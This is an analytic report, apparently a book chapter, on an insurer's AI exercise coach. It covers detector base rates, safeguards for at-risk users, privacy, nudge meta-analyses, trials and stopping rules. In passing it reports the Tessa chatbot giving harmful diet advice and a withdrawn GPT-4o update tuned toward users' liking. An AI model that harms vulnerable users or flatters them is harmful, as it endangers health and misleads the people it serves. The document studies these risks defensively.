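A personal trainer who overlooks black ice puts one client in danger. Suppose that 10,000 people each have their own trainer, and each trainer independently overlooks the ice on one icy morning in twenty (the figures are invented). About 500 people then get bad advice every icy morning. If a single coach with the same error rate advises everyone, all 10,000 get bad advice on one icy morning in twenty and nobody does on the rest. The average number of people who get bad advice is the same, but a hospital can cope with a few extra fractures each icy morning far more easily than with all of them at once.

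The road-sign nudge spread faster than the evidence for it. At least 27 American states adopted the death counts from 2012 onwards, and at least 90 million drivers encountered them. The campaign was cheap, and people widely believed that it worked. Each state that copied the idea relied on that untested assumption. In Illinois, the transport department, the state police and the public health department all supported the campaign. Hall and Madsen measured the harm only in Texas, so other states may have done better or worse.

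One advantage of a shared error is that a single correction reaches everyone. NEDA could stop Tessa's diet advice in a day, whereas retraining thousands of human advisers would have taken much longer. This helps only if someone with the power to act notices the error.

### How many people a detector misses

The obvious remedy is software that recognises who is at risk. Suppose the coach has 10,000 users, and a push to exercise would harm 200 of them, for instance because they are recovering from an eating disorder. A detector catches 80 percent of those 200 and wrongly flags 10 percent of everyone else. These illustrative figures divide the users into four groups.

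| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would be harmed | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Would benefit | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,140 | 8,860 | 10,000 |

If the coach nudges only people without a flag, it still harms 40 people and withholds a useful prompt from 980 others. Only 160 of the 1,140 flags (14 percent) are right. Most flags are wrong, even though the detector isn't especially bad, because people who aren't at risk outnumber those who are by 49 to 1. Even a small error rate among people who aren't at risk produces many false alarms.

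Whether to nudge depends on how bad one harm is compared with one benefit. Nudging people without a flag produces 8,820 benefits and 40 harms, so it is justified only if one harm counts as much as fewer than about 220 benefits. Nudging flagged people produces 980 benefits and 160 harms, so for them the limit is about 6 benefits per harm. The detector is therefore useful if one harm counts as much as 6 to 220 benefits. If a harm counts for less than that, the coach might as well nudge everyone, and if it counts for more, the coach should nudge no one.

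A relapse into an eating disorder can last for years and can kill. If the benefit is a single pleasant walk, a relapse surely outweighs 220 walks, and the coach should not push exercise on anybody. If the benefit is a year of better health, the comparison is much closer. The limit of 220 also holds only if every prompt works. If only one in ten of the people who could benefit goes for a walk because of the prompt, the limit falls to 22.

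An average can also hide which group the errors affect most. Suppose 100 of the 200 people at risk are thin, and the detector catches 95 of them but only 65 of the other 100. It catches 80 percent overall, but 35 of the 40 people it misses are in the heavier group. Wang and colleagues' results suggest this kind of gap, so an insurer should check the detector separately for each group.

### Safeguards that don't depend on perfect detection

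The simplest safeguard is a message that does little harm when it reaches the wrong person. The coach can leave out calories, weight and streaks, and offer rest as an equal choice. This helps the 40 people the detector misses, as well as those who never mention their illness. *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026) warns that even neutral questions about healthy eating can draw replies whose wording feeds an intrusive preoccupation with food.

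The coach should also stay silent when it is too uncertain. If a harm weighs as much as *k* benefits, a nudge is worth sending only if the chance of harm is below 1/(*k* + 1). With *k* at 100, that is about 1 percent. The coach could then nudge people without a flag, whose risk is 0.45 percent (40 in 8,860), but not flagged people, whose risk is 14 percent. This rule conflicts with how many bandit algorithms learn, which is by deliberately trying options with uncertain results. Developers should therefore first determine which messages are safe for which people, and allow experiments only among those.

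Even when the system should stop pushing a user, it should still help. The coach, for example, should tell the customer with the swollen calf to call a doctor. Wang and colleagues likewise oppose refusing every question about food or exercise, because doing so would treat ordinary concerns as illness and deny people useful guidance.

Asking users is often better than inferring what they need, but they may agree to prompts that would harm them. Suppose the coach asks the 1,140 flagged users whether they want exercise prompts. All 980 who would benefit agree, and so do half of the 160 who would be harmed, perhaps because they see no problem. Asking then restores 980 useful prompts and exposes 80 more people to harm, which is worthwhile only if one harm counts for less than about 12 benefits. A "yes" should therefore not override strong signs of danger, but the coach should always respect a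 "no". It also helps to ask something users can easily judge, such as "Do you want messages about exercise this month?", rather than "Do you have an eating disorder?", which requires a diagnosis.

The insurer should send no exercise prompts to groups that the prompts could seriously harm, such as people with a fracture or people in treatment for an eating disorder. They could still use the rest of the app, such as the calendar or a conversation about sleep. A customer should be able to opt out of the prompts without giving a reason, since she may not want her insurer to know it.

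Children need a separate version of the coach, which should have no calorie or weight targets. Thompson (2026), in *AI-Generated Meal Plans For Dieting Teens Could Be Harmful, Study Warns*, reports that AI meal plans for teenagers cut calories by roughly a full meal a day. Science News Explores' *AI may be giving teens bad diet advice* adds that such low-calorie diets could put teenagers at higher risk of disordered eating. In a family plan, the parent can enter each child's age when opening the account, which is more reliable than guessing it from how the child writes.

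Finally, users need to be able to reach a person. NEDA was closing its helpline, which had run for more than twenty years, as it began promoting Tessa, so the people most likely to need a person had fewer ways to reach one. The person responsible for the coach should have the authority to switch off a message the same day. The insurer's contract should also forbid the software company from adding features without a new safety test, since NEDA and Cass were still disputing who had approved Tessa's upgrade after the harm had occurred.

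Deciding when the coach should contact somebody itself is harder. In a training exercise from *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026), a user tells a chatbot that they are panicking but also asks for privacy. Trainees discuss whether the chatbot should alert a parent, teacher or doctor, and whether it should tell the user. Base rates are part of the answer. If the coach alerted someone for every flag, six out of seven alerts would be false, and 980 families would get a needless, frightening call. An alert should require an explicit statement of serious danger. The customer should choose the contact in advance, and the coach should tell her when it alerts them, unless telling her would add to the danger.

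### What better reading costs in privacy

More data could reduce context errors, but someone has to collect and keep that data. According to Nallur and colleagues, a phone can profile a customer's travel, shopping, health and finances. The review of facial expression research recommends adding voice, posture, physiological signals and past interactions. Each source might help the coach recognise a bad day but could also reveal things she has told nobody.

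Suppose reading all private messages improves the detector, so that it catches 90 percent of those at risk and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest (again invented figures). The coach then harms 20 people instead of 40 and withholds prompts from 490 instead of 980. This improvement requires reading the messages of 10,000 people, or 500 for each harm prevented, and most of them were never in danger.

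The flags are themselves a risk. They amount to a list of people with a suspected illness, most of whom don't have it, and the operator is a health insurer. Someone listed by mistake could face awkward questions or a worse offer without learning why. The software should therefore work out any flag on the customer's phone, use it only to hold back messages and delete it soon afterwards. The insurer should never receive it. This makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the detector works equally well for everyone, but volunteers who agree to share their data could make most of that checking possible.

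Often the coach can avoid the trade-off by collecting less. With a "Not today" button, users can tell it not to push them that day, and it doesn't need to know whether the reason is a sore knee, a funeral or an eating disorder. If half of the 40 people the ordinary detector misses used the button before the coach pushed them, the button would prevent as many harms as reading everyone's messages. It wouldn't help people who don't realise they are at risk, so the coach's messages still have to be worded safely for them. But the insurer should try the button before asking to read anyone's messages.

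## Measuring effects and deciding when to stop

An insurer's walking coach may interpret a customer's day correctly every time and still fail to get her walking. In that case, the insurer can't justify the coach as good for her health, and the coach still takes up her attention and uses her data. The insurer needs evidence that the coach changes what people do, that the change lasts and that they are better off for it. Research on nudges in general provides less of this evidence than their popularity suggests.

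### How well does the average nudge work?

Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022) combined more than 450 results from over 200 studies, with about 2.1 million participants, in *The effectiveness of nudging*. They estimated an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, which they later corrected to 0.43. If people's daily steps have a standard deviation of 3,000, an effect of 0.43 would mean 1,290 extra steps a day, almost two-thirds of what the insurer wants.

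The figure is probably much too high because of publication bias. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the tendency for large, positive and statistically significant results to be reported more often. Suppose 100 teams test a nudge that has no effect. Two or three will find a significant improvement by luck, and if only those teams publish, readers will see only successes. A small study reaches significance only if its effect is large, so when small studies report bigger effects than large ones do, unpublished failures are a likely explanation.

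Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data. They averaged over many models of publication bias, giving more weight to those that predicted the data best. Because some studies contributed several results, they also repeated the analysis with only the most precise result from each study.

| Kind of nudge | Before correction | After correction | After correction, most precise results only |
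|---|---|---|---|
| Information, such as a label | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Assistance, such as a reminder | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Structure, such as a default | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

A coach that mostly sends reminders is relying on assistance, and for that category the evidence favours an average effect of zero by about nine to one. The walks that the coach books by default belong to the structure category, where the evidence is undecided. The title "No evidence" slightly overstates the result, since the most precise results favour some overall effect by about three to one. Maier and colleagues also found that effects vary in nearly every category, so some nudges may work even where the average one doesn't.

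Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) gives more weight to this variation. About 91 percent of the published estimates are positive, but the corrections for publication bias assume that true effects form a symmetrical bell curve. If the curve's centre is near zero, almost half of all nudges must backfire, and the models have to assume that the missing failures went unpublished. The data would also fit a different explanation, in which few nudges backfire, most do very little and some do a lot.

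That is a good objection to treating the near-zero average as settled. Replication Index also calculates, by Maier's method, that the positive true effects average 0.26. This gives an operator limited reassurance, because the positive half of any bell curve centred on zero has a positive average, and the operator doesn't know in advance which half its nudge belongs to.

Later reviews have mostly found small averages too. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) pooled 269 meta-analyses of incentives, nudges and boosts. The average effect was 0.17 before correction and 0.06 afterwards. If the true effects follow a bell curve around that average, they vary enough that about three in ten interventions push people the wrong way. *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) summarises a review of 14 meta-analyses in which the corrected average was indistinguishable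 from zero and nothing reliably predicted which nudges would succeed. Hardaker, Asanov and Bartoš (2025) reached a similarly negative conclusion about behavioural interventions against climate change, based on 144 estimates from 91 studies.

Food may be a partial exception. *Small on average* (Busch, 2026) reports on a meta-analysis of 110 studies in which changing defaults or what is available worked consistently better than labels and information campaigns. But food studies still need a close look. The largest effect in Mertens and colleagues' data, 3.08 standard deviations, came from a cafeteria where diners ate more when served bigger portions. According to Replication Index, the figure is so large because everyone who finished the main dish got the same score, which made the standard deviation artificially small. Measured by calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.8.

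### Why effects shrink

One way to avoid publication bias is to count every trial, published or not. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) covers all 126 trials run by two of the largest nudge units in the United States, teams that test nudges for government agencies. The trials included 23 million people. On average, the nudges raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples.

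The 1.4-point figure is the better guide to what a large operator should expect from a message, but it doesn't measure the effect of defaults, which the comparison excluded. The journal average is hard to interpret. Uri, Joe and Leif (2022) object in *Meaningless Means #2* that it includes invalid tests and combines results that can't sensibly be averaged.

Nudge units may have a milder form of the same problem. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, found suggestive but not conclusive statistical evidence that the units under-report results in which a nudge backfired. A complete list of trials doesn't prevent this, because a team can still choose which outcomes to emphasise. The researchers also compared 32 of one unit's published analysis plans with its final reports, and found that 28 of the plans did not specify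 a sample size. Without a specified sample size, a team can keep collecting data until the result looks good, though the comparison doesn't show that anybody did this.

Effects can also shrink because the original study measured too narrow an outcome or stopped too soon. *Scaling Nudges* (Saccardo, Dai et al., 2025) revisited a large trial of text reminders about COVID-19 vaccination. Within four weeks, the reminders raised vaccinations at the healthcare provider that sent them by 2.8 percentage points, but vaccinations anywhere in California by only 1.0 point. After eight weeks, the statewide gain was 0.05 points, which could easily be chance. Most people who responded would have got the vaccine anyway, elsewhere or a little later. Earlier vaccination is still useful in a pandemic, but a customer gains very little from a lunchtime walk that replaces an evening walk.

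Saccardo and colleagues also found that nudges tend to work less well on people with little motivation, so the insurer's coach may have the most effect on customers who already like walking.

### Randomising the same person many times

An app can test its nudges in a micro-randomised trial, repeatedly choosing at random whether to send each user a message. Researchers then compare what people do after a message with what they do when none is sent. The HeartSteps app randomised its messages up to five times a day for six weeks, so a few dozen participants yielded thousands of comparisons.

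*MRT for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021) uses HeartSteps to explain what such a trial estimates, the "causal excursion effect". In simplified notation, the effect at moment *t* is

E[*Y*ₜ(1) − *Y*ₜ(0)],

where *Y*ₜ(1) is the number of steps she takes in the next half hour if the app sends a suggestion, and *Y*ₜ(0) is the number if it stays silent. E is the average over everyone who could receive a message at that moment, given whatever messages the trial had already sent them. The estimate therefore belongs to a particular schedule. A suggestion that works once a week may do nothing as the fifth of the day.

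The app must also record the probability of sending each message. If it sends more messages on sunny days, analysts who simply compare outcomes with and without a message would attribute the effect of the sunshine to the message. They can correct for this by weighting the decisions, but only if they know the probabilities.

In the first HeartSteps trial, which lasted six weeks, a walking suggestion added an average of 59 steps in the following 30 minutes, a gain of 24 percent. At the start it had added 271 steps, more than doubling the count, so the later suggestions can't have added much. Suggestions to interrupt sitting had no detectable effect on steps, but this is weaker evidence that they failed, because a person can stand up without walking.

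Fifty-nine steps take well under a minute, and the trial's half-hour window has the same weakness as counting vaccinations at one provider, because it doesn't show whether a walk was extra or one she would have taken at six o'clock anyway. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* describes a second HeartSteps trial that lasted a year, long enough to follow the fading. But every participant got the app, so the random messages alone can't show whether using it for a year is better than not having it. An operator needs both a trial that randomizes messages, to find out which ones work at which moments, and a trial that compares people who have the coach with people who don't.

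### Trials of AI coaches and recommendations

The largest trial of an adaptive coach so far made the second kind of comparison. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)* (Armento Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,463 Fitbit users to four groups. One group got no nudges. For the other three, software chose messages from the same prepared set, at random for one group, by fixed rules based on a questionnaire for another, and by reinforcement learning for the third.

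After a month, the reinforcement learning group walked 296 more steps a day than the group without nudges. It walked 218 more than the random group and 238 more than the fixed-rule group. Those two groups had therefore gained only about 80 and 60 steps from their nudges, so choosing the message well evidently mattered more than just sending one. After two months, the lead over people without nudges was 210 steps, about a tenth of the 2,000 that the insurer wants. The main analysis covered only 7,711 of the people assigned. If people who found the messages annoying dropped out of the data more often, the true gain is smaller.

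An older trial found a much larger increase. *Randomized trial of two artificial intelligence coaching interventions to increase physical activity*, published in 2021, reports that cancer survivors with an AI coach added 3,618 steps a day over four weeks, while a control group added 886. But the control group's interval ran from a loss of 895 steps to a gain of 2,667, so the difference is very uncertain. A third group received text messages and improved early on, but the improvement didn't last the four weeks.

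PEARL's software selected messages that people had prepared. *Bloom* (2025), by Matthew Jörke and colleagues, instead tested conversation with a language model in a four-week trial with 54 people. All of them used an exercise app, and for some it included a language-model coach. Both groups became more active, with no significant difference between them, though the coached group's attitudes to exercise improved more. The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect of the coach on activity, but it suggests that an operator shouldn't credit the chatbot with gains that come from the rest of the app or from joining a study.

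The evidence on shopping covers how people feel about their choices more than how well they choose. Luo, Kumar and Yazdanmehr (2026), in *AI Nudging and Decision Quality*, had 837 American students pick a product from a mock online shop. Some saw a badge like "Amazon's Choice", which an algorithm awards for undisclosed reasons, and others saw "Best Seller". The product with the badge either matched the preferences in the students' instructions or didn't.

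Students found the algorithmic badge slightly less transparent (4.74 against 5.08). Those who found a badge more transparent were also more confident in their choice, and this link was about twice as strong when the product matched the preferences. Luo and colleagues count confidence as part of decision quality, but a shopper can be confident in a poor choice. The link between transparency and confidence may also have other causes, because the researchers randomized which badge students saw, not how transparent they found it. In *Talking Shoppers Into Buying?*, Luo and Yazdanmehr propose to test the hypothesis that shoppers are less likely to notice a poor match when a chatbot recommends the product in conversation.

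### More steps and a better life

Evaluators can measure a change in behaviour well and still not know whether it left people better off. Buying more may lead to regret, saving more may leave bills unpaid, and walking more may cause pain.

The economists Hunt Allcott and Judd Kessler measured the difference for one well-known nudge in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges* (2019). An energy company in New York State sent households reports comparing their gas use with their neighbours'. Evaluations of such reports usually add up the energy saved and subtract the cost of printing and posting. They ignore the drawbacks for the household, such as a colder living room, time spent on insulation or the discomfort of being told that the neighbours do better.

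Allcott and Kessler instead asked recipients to choose between further reports and various sums of money, with real consequences. The average household would have paid a little under three dollars for another year of reports. Roughly a third would have paid nothing, and some of those wanted money to accept them. The reports still did more good than harm, but the usual method overstated the gain by a factor of 2.4.

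The insurer could copy this cheaply by offering a random sample of customers a choice between three more months of reminders and a few euros off their next bill, and varying the discount. A customer who would give up five euros to keep the reminders presumably values them, while one who would pay to stop them is worse off by her own judgment, regardless of her step count.

Willingness to pay is an imperfect measure. A customer who neglects her future health will undervalue a coach that protects it, one who has grown attached to the coach may overvalue it, and five euros mean more to a poor customer than to a rich one. So the insurer should also check the customer's progress toward the goal she wrote down at the start, for example by asking about her back if she wanted less back pain.

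### An average that hides harm

Suppose the coach gets 80 percent of customers to walk 400 more steps a day, while the other 20 percent walk 600 fewer (invented figures). The average gain is 0.8 × 400 − 0.2 × 600 = 200 steps. The insurer could truthfully announce a success, although one customer in five now walks less than before. Such a split is plausible, since Zhou, Fukuoka and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Machine Learning–Based Automated Personalized Daily Step Goals*, note growing evidence that fixed step goals can discourage people and even reduce their activity.

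Finding the average takes a large trial. The usual formula for the number of people in each of two equal groups is

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ δ² ≈ 16σ² ÷ δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome and δ is the effect to detect. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of finding the effect if it exists. With σ = 3,000 and δ = 200, *n* is 16 × 9,000,000 ÷ 40,000 = 3,600 people per group. The standard deviation is realistic. In *Does physical activity counselling enhance the effects of a pedometer-based intervention*, it was 3,047 steps before the programme began. By the same formula, a trial the size of *Bloom*, with about 27 people per group, could reliably detect only a difference of some 2,300 steps.

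The insurer can run the trial with fewer participants if it also measures their steps beforehand. If the earlier and later counts correlate at 0.7, it needs only about half as many.

Detecting an effect within a subgroup takes a larger trial because only some of the participants belong to it. To detect an effect of 200 steps in a group that makes up a fifth of customers, the insurer needs 3,600 people from that group in each arm, or 18,000 per arm overall. Detecting a loss of 600 steps takes only 400 people from the group per arm, and a trial with 3,600 people per arm would include 720. But the insurer has to know which group to check. If it checks 20 separate groups at the usual threshold, it has a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm. If it tightens the threshold to compensate, it needs almost 750 people per arm from the harmed group, slightly more than the 720 it has. It should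 therefore name a few groups beforehand for which harm is likely, such as people with joint pain or very low step counts.

Measuring only the people who stay can also hide harm. Suppose half of the customers who walk less delete the app, and the insurer leaves them out of the average. The average gain rises from 200 steps to 289, although nobody has improved. The insurer should count everyone it assigned to the coach, including those who left.

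### Watching the coach in use

The insurer has to keep measuring the coach's effects for as long as it runs, even after a good trial before launch. The coach keeps learning, so the version customers have in June differs from the one the insurer tested in January.

The log should record which messages the coach considered, which it sent, the probability of sending each one, and what the customer did next. It should also include the times the coach sent nothing, since analysts need them for comparison.

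Some customers should get no nudges. With their agreement, the insurer could send no reminders to 2,000 of the 20,000 customers, chosen at random, for six months, and then swap them for others. A group of that size is enough to detect an average effect of 200 steps. These customers keep the app and can ask it anything. The insurer doesn't yet know whether the reminders would benefit them. Because the effect of the HeartSteps suggestions faded quickly, the insurer should keep such a group even after the reminders have been shown to work.

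Opt-out rates are useful mainly when they rise, because a low rate may only reflect inertia. The insurer should also ask a sample of customers, including some who have left, whether they regret acting on a particular message. The sample should be random because people who volunteer their opinion are likely to be the keenest or the angriest.

For each group named in advance, the insurer should set a limit on harm before it sees any data. Suppose it pauses the nudges for a group when the estimated effect falls below −300 steps. If the group makes up a fifth of customers, the insurer will pause the nudges about 97 percent of the time when the true loss is 600 steps, and about 3 percent of the time when there is no real change. With ten such groups, the chance of at least one needless pause is one in four. That is acceptable, because customers in a needlessly paused group only miss a few weeks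 of reminders. The insurer should also set separate limits for reports of pain and injury, since a customer who reaches her step target while limping is also being harmed.

An update to the language model can change the coach's tone or judgement even if the rest of the software stays the same. The insurer should first run the new version on logged situations and compare its choices with the old version's, then give it to a small random group while the others keep the old one. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update had passed a short comparison based on what users liked, so this test needs to measure regret and harm as well.

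### When to switch it off

The insurer should write its stopping rules before the trial, because by the end it will have spent money on the coach and will want it to have worked. The rules should set a single date for judging success. If the coach has no effect, but the insurer checks ten times as the data come in and stops at the first significant gain, it will wrongly declare success about 10 percent of the time, instead of the 2.5 percent expected from a single check. The insurer can still check for harm every month.

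With 2,000 customers who get no nudges, the 95 percent interval around the estimated gain extends about 140 steps either way. If 200 steps is the smallest gain that would justify the nudges, the rules could look like this (all limits are illustrative).

| Result | What the insurer does |
|---|---|
| After six months, even the top of the interval is below 200 steps | Switches off the nudges for everyone |
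| The interval includes both 0 and 200 | Extends the trial once by three months, and switches off the nudges if the answer is still unclear |
| The whole interval is above 0, but customers' own goals have not improved | Stops nudging for steps and asks customers what would help |
| A group passes its harm limit | Pauses the nudges for that group the same day |
| More than 10 percent of the sample regret following a kind of message | Withdraws that kind of message |
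| The software company changes the model | Returns to a small test group |

The second rule rightly puts the burden of proof on the coach. Customers lose little if a useful reminder disappears, since they can set an alarm, but they lose more if the insurer keeps steering them for years based on a result it never managed to confirm. Not every failure requires switching everything off, though. Prégent and Grinbaum's measures for unacceptable manipulation include corrective actions, design changes and restrictions on use, and the same range suits a message that merely doesn't work.

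Rules like these are easy to break unnoticed. Maier and colleagues recommend that nudge units publish their analysis plans and report every planned test. They also suggest small rewards for anyone who finds a mismatch between plan and report. The insurer could adopt all of this at little cost. It should also let the independent reviewer who holds the logs trigger a pause, because the insurer has its own interest in the step count.
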